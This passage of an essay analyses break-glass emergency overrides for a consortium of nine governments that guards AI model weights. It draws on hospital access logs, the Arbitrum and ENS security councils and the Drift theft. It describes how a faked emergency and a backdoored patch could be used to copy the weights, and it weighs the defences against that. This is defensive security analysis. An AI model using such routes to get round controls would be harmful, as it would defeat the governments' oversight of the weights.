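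Povey calls such an edit "questionable", because it needs more privileges than the user has but may well be justified. His "optimistic" system still blocks dangerous actions, but it allows questionable ones, which a conventional system would also block. It records them so that an administrator can reverse any that turn out to be improper. This works if people rarely need such actions and mostly behave well, and if the administrator can repair any damage.

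The need to repair the damage rules out many emergency operations. Under Povey's rules, users can run a questionable operation only if somebody has certified a second operation that reverses it. The system must also record everything needed for the reversal in a log that nobody can alter. By this test, the founders could allow an emergency change to a machine's settings but not an emergency decryption of the weights, because no operation reverses a leak.

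*Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (Brucker and Petritsch, 2009) explains that organisations usually prepare for emergencies by creating special accounts in advance. They put the login details where staff can get them quickly, such as on a smart card or a printed sheet, then monitor any use of the accounts and clean up afterwards. These accounts often have very broad powers, so a person who needs one file may get access to every file.

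Brucker and Petritsch propose emergency levels instead, each of which adds particular permissions to the normal rules. A separate rule determines who may switch a level on or off. In their example, only the owner of a medical record can normally change or delete it. The emergency level lets every user read the record, perhaps to check a patient's medication, but not change it. A level can also impose duties, such as more detailed logging.

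### When the exception becomes routine

Break-glass access suits hospitals because a doctor who can't open a record may harm a patient. In 2006 Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg published a study of one month's access logs from a Norwegian hospital records system, where staff could open a record outside their normal access by giving a reason. Staff did so about 295,000 times that month. More than 40% of the roughly 12,000 users relied on the exception, opening over half of the roughly 99,000 patients' records.

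Røstad and Edsberg concluded that this was too frequent and widespread to count as exceptional. They also thought auditing the log for misuse was infeasible, because the log was so large and the recorded reasons were often standard phrases that explained nothing.

Reviewing one month's log at five minutes per case would take almost 25,000 hours, or the work of about 160 full-time staff. Checking a random 1% would be manageable, but if one case in a thousand was snooping, the sample would contain only about three of the 295 improper cases. The reviewer would still have to recognise them from a reason like "treatment".

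This can happen without anyone behaving badly. Suppose a nurse moves to another ward and her access rights aren't updated. She uses the exception, finds it takes ten seconds, and picks the first reason on the list. Her patients get their treatment, so nobody hurries to correct her rights, and the next nurse learns to do the same.

The study is 20 years old and covers a single system, so its figures are a poor guide to hospitals today and an even poorer one to governments. The nine founders might use an override a few times a year and could read every case. They could still slip into the same habit if the normal rule was so slow that officials began to treat the override as the usual way to install patches. Reviewers should therefore also ask why the normal rule didn't work. Brucker and Petritsch similarly say that organisations should design the regular rules to minimise the need for emergency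 access.

### The Arbitrum Security Council

Arbitrum, a network for digital money and financial programs, has given a small group emergency powers that have been used repeatedly. It runs on top of a larger network, Ethereum, whose currency is ETH. Holders of Arbitrum's token, ARB, govern the network by voting through an organisation called ArbitrumDAO.

A change to the software normally takes at least 42 days, according to Arbitrum DAO's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*. If nine of the 12 elected members of the Security Council sign, they can make any change immediately, but only in "a true security emergency", such as a critical vulnerability in the network. Afterwards the council must publish a full report justifying the action, but the constitution sets no deadline. Token holders can vote to restrict the power or abolish it.

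The constitution also advises voters not to elect more than three people from any one organisation. Four members can block an action, so this limit keeps a single organisation from having a veto.

The council also needs nine signatures for routine changes, which take effect only after a delay, so its emergency route is faster but needs just as many signatures. (Routine changes once needed seven, and OpenZeppelin's *Constitutional AIP* reviews the proposal to raise the number.) The founders could copy the emergency route to act faster, but it would not help if four governments were silent, because four missing members would also block Arbitrum's council. At the 5% failure rates used earlier, the council would be blocked in about 0.2% of years.

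Several of the council's emergency actions have been ordinary repairs. In September 2024 it fixed two flaws, one of which could have let someone block normal users from the network. The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* explained what it had done and why. A repair in October 2025 took about two hours from the first warning, according to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). In May 2026 a flaw turned up in the software that carries out the voters' decisions. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) reports that the repair took about 66 hours and blocked one dangerous function, with a permanent fix to follow.

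### Taking back stolen money

On 21 April 2026 the council used the same power to seize 30,766 ETH, worth about $71 million, from a thieves' account without having its key. The thieves had stolen about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a separate financial project, and moved part of it to Arbitrum.

*Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), Arbitrum's notice of the seizure, says that the council replaced a piece of Arbitrum's software on Ethereum with a version that could send instructions in somebody else's name. The council used that version to transfer the money out of the thieves' account, then restored the original software, all in one indivisible operation. The money went to an address from which only Arbitrum's voters can release it.

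The council did this again on 30 October, after thieves stole $6.43 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, a total reported in Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026). It seized about 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million ARB, together worth about $30 million. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) reports that the operation also invalidated any transactions the thieves had signed in advance.

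Returning the money takes much longer. Binance asked for it on 5 November and expected the process to take about 49 days, according to 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). It also offered to cover council members' legal liabilities without limit. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported that the vote reached quorum on 2 December and was due to close two days later, followed by a wait of at least 18 days.

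Many people in the industry defended the April seizure. The investor Dan Robinson said in DL News' *Arbitrum takes back $71m from Kelp DAO hacker*, "Decentralisation is not a suicide pact." Robby Greenfield, commenting below Arbitrum's notice, also supported the seizure and contrasted it with Aave, a lending service whose normal voting was too slow to adjust its risk settings during the same crisis.

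But Greenfield pointed out that the power "is not scoped to recovery", since the council could add the same function again for another purpose. Another commenter complained that nobody had published criteria for using it, and said that "governance shouldn't rely on luck". The constitution available in November, after the second seizure, still had no rule about stolen money. *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) also objected to how much power the upgrade system concentrates.

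Other critics feared that the authorities would force the council to seize money in future. So far, courts have been more concerned with money it has already seized. Voters approved the release of the Kelp money in May with 90.96% support, but a court order of 1 May had already restricted its movement because people with court judgments against North Korea claimed it, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). The Arbitrum Foundation's *Constitutional AIP* reports that the court allowed a transfer to the company Aave LLC, as long as the restriction still applied to the money. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) adds that a council might trace stolen money to the wrong account and take it from an innocent person.

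Arbitrum's council has used its emergency power at least five times in just over two years, few enough that anyone can examine each case, unlike at the Norwegian hospitals. But the council has gone from using the power to repair the network to using it to take money from particular accounts. The constitution may allow this, because it gives a critical vulnerability only as an example of an emergency. The founders would need much tighter wording and machines that enforce it.

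### Why a lower threshold needs narrower powers

If the founders let any four of them decrypt the weights in an emergency, and let those four decide what counts as one, an attacker who controls four shares only has to declare an emergency. At a 5% compromise rate, the yearly chance of a breach rises from 0.0001% to 0.064%, about 560 times as high. An ordinary four-of-nine key carries the same risk, because an override that grants the same powers at a lower threshold in effect replaces the original threshold.

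Requiring proof of an emergency helps only if someone other than the approvers judges the proof. In Wang's scheme for digital assets, independent custodians each withhold part of the credentials until a verifier, such as a notary, confirms that an agreed event has happened. If the founders' verifier also had a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the founders, the chance of a breach would fall from 0.064% to 0.0032%. Requiring a signature from a fifth founder instead would reduce it by almost as much.

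Wang's security argument assumes that the verifier gets the facts right and that the custodians don't collude. These are strong assumptions when governments can pressure both. The custodians can disable the override by destroying the pieces they hold, but only before anyone has used it.

The other option is to limit what four founders can do. On the rough figures in the previous section, wrongly releasing the weights does 1,000 units of harm and needlessly pausing training does 1. The expected harm from the existing risk that six compromised founders release the weights is then about 0.0012 units a year. Letting four founders pause training would add 0.0006, while letting four decrypt the weights would raise the total to 0.64. The override's powers therefore matter far more than whether it needs four or five signatures.

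### Stopping, patching and starting

ENS, a service that gives readable names to addresses on Ethereum, has a council that can cancel a decision voters have approved if, for example, an attacker has captured the vote. According to ENS's *security council*, it can't propose or amend anything. The suggested threshold is four of eight members. At the 5% rates, enough members to cancel a decision would be compromised in 0.037% of years, and too few would be available in 0.0015%. The low threshold is easier to accept because compromised members could only cancel decisions.

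ENS warns that whoever captured its whole council could cancel every decision, including one to abolish the council, so anyone may remove the council's power after two years. The same risk gives the founders another reason to make halts expire.

An emergency group that can start actions, not just stop them, is a much better target for attackers. On 1 April 2026 thieves took about $285 million from a trading service called Drift Protocol in twelve minutes. Travers Smith describes how they posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences and deposited over $1 million of their own money to win trust. They ended up with the equivalent of a signed blank cheque from Drift's security council, with no delay before they could use it. Each emergency approval from the founders should therefore name one exact act and expire within a day.

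| Emergency act | Worst misuse | Can the founders undo it? | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a model or cut a connection | A needless outage | Mostly, by restarting | One founder for three days, three for longer |
| Switch off one function | Staff lose a tool they need | Yes | Four |
| Put new code in one named program | A back door | They can remove the code, but not recover what it leaked | Four, plus an outside reviewer |
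| Start a training run | A dangerous model | Only if they stop it in time | Six |
| Decrypt or copy the weights | Somebody steals the model | No | Six |
| Change the approval rules or logs | The other limits disappear | Perhaps not | Six |

Patches are the hardest to classify. Technically, both of Arbitrum's seizures were software upgrades that lasted for a single operation. The original software was then restored, but the money was not returned, so an expiry date doesn't undo what a patch has already done. The founders therefore have to limit which programs an emergency patch can change and what those programs can reach.

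Machines can enforce part of this. Brucker and Petritsch define one set of rules as at least as strict as another if it allows nothing that the other forbids. If an emergency change only shortens a list of permitted commands, a machine can compare the old and new lists to confirm that nothing was added. A machine usually can't confirm that new code is free of back doors, so people have to read the code.

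### An urgent patch with four states silent

If three approvals were enough for narrow fixes, as suggested earlier, the founders wouldn't need an override for most patches. But suppose they still require six to patch the program engineers use to manage the data centres remotely, because it runs close to the weights.

At nine on a Monday morning, the security team learns that criminals are exploiting a flaw in this program at other companies. The maker has released a fix. But a cyber attack has cut off the offices in the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea that hold those states' shares, so only the Five Eyes can answer. The founders might have agreed on the following procedure:

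1. The security team sends its evidence and the patch to all nine founders and asks for the usual six approvals. The emergency route opens if six haven't arrived after six hours and fewer than four founders have refused.
2. Four founders sign the exact patch. So does a reviewer from an independent laboratory on a list that all nine chose in advance. These signatures expire after 24 hours.
3. The machines accept new code for that one program. They reject anything that would decrypt or export the weights, start a model, or change the logs or approval rules.
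4. Machines in several countries notify all nine founders automatically, through their embassies as well. The patch then waits 12 hours, during which four objections stop it.
5. The emergency authority ends when the machines install the patch. Another patch needs a new request.
6. The patch needs six ordinary approvals within 14 days. Without them, the machines switch off remote management.
7. Within 30 days a panel chosen in advance reports on whether the emergency was real and why the normal rule failed.
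8. If the panel finds that it was false, the founders that signed must pay the others' losses, and the route closes until six founders reopen it. It also closes after three patches that six founders haven't approved afterwards.

At half past nine, without waiting for any of this, Canada switches off remote management, which it can do alone for three days. The criminals can no longer get in, though engineers have to travel to the data centres to work.

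By three in the afternoon, all five reachable founders have approved the patch. That is one short of the normal threshold, so the emergency route opens. The reviewer finishes at eight in the evening, the 12 hours pass without objections, and the machines install the patch on Tuesday morning. This timetable seems realistic, since Arbitrum's repairs took between two hours and nearly three days. When the four missing governments come back online the following week, two of them inspect and approve the patch, bringing the total to seven approvals.

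Under this procedure, four founders can still block the patch by objecting, but no longer by staying silent. A government that has been cut off might oppose the patch and have no way to say so. That risk would be unacceptable if the others were decrypting the weights, but it seems tolerable for one patch to one program, with a review afterwards.

The sixth step exists because removing the patch after 14 days would bring back the flaw. If the four governments were still offline, the engineers would have to work on site again. This is inconvenient, but it gives the other five governments a reason to keep looking for their partners. The three-patch limit could also be a problem in a long crisis, since a fourth urgent flaw would have to wait.

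### A false emergency

Now suppose there is no attack, and the Five Eyes want the weights for themselves. They make up a flaw in the remote-management program and send out a patch with a back door. They choose a night when South Korea's government is in turmoil and doesn't answer. The Netherlands, Germany and Japan object, but three objections aren't enough to stop the patch.

The Five Eyes still can't declare an emergency and decrypt the weights, because the machines reject that command however many emergency signatures it has. They also can't lower the normal threshold or keep the patch secret. And they need the reviewer, who may notice that the claimed flaw doesn't exist. They could avoid this by keeping a real flaw in reserve until they needed it, but the reviewer would still read the patch.

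If the reviewer misses the back door or gives in to pressure, the machines will install it after 12 hours. The back door might then let the Five Eyes copy the weights of a running model. Two weeks later the patch would fail to get a sixth approval, and the machines would switch the program off, but the copy would still exist.

Any one of the three objecting founders can prevent this by using the kill switch during the 12 hours. The readable weights then disappear from the chips, and the Five Eyes are one share short of loading them again. But this would cause an outage for everyone, possibly over a patch that turned out to be harmless. The US, as host, might also have cut the cable to its data centres before the stop command arrived.

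The penalties are weaker than they look, because five governments that have just taken the weights may refuse to compensate anyone for losses and won't mind if the emergency route closes. The procedure also doesn't restrain a host that ignores it and sends engineers into its own data centres.

The founders could reduce the risk further by limiting emergency changes to removing permissions and requiring six approvals for all new code. A machine could check the emergency changes, and four dishonest founders couldn't use one to install a back door. Arbitrum's repair in May 2026, which blocked a single function, suggests removing permissions is sometimes enough to contain a flaw until a permanent fix is ready. In the Monday example, remote management would stay off until a sixth government answered, and engineers would drive to the data centres in the meantime.
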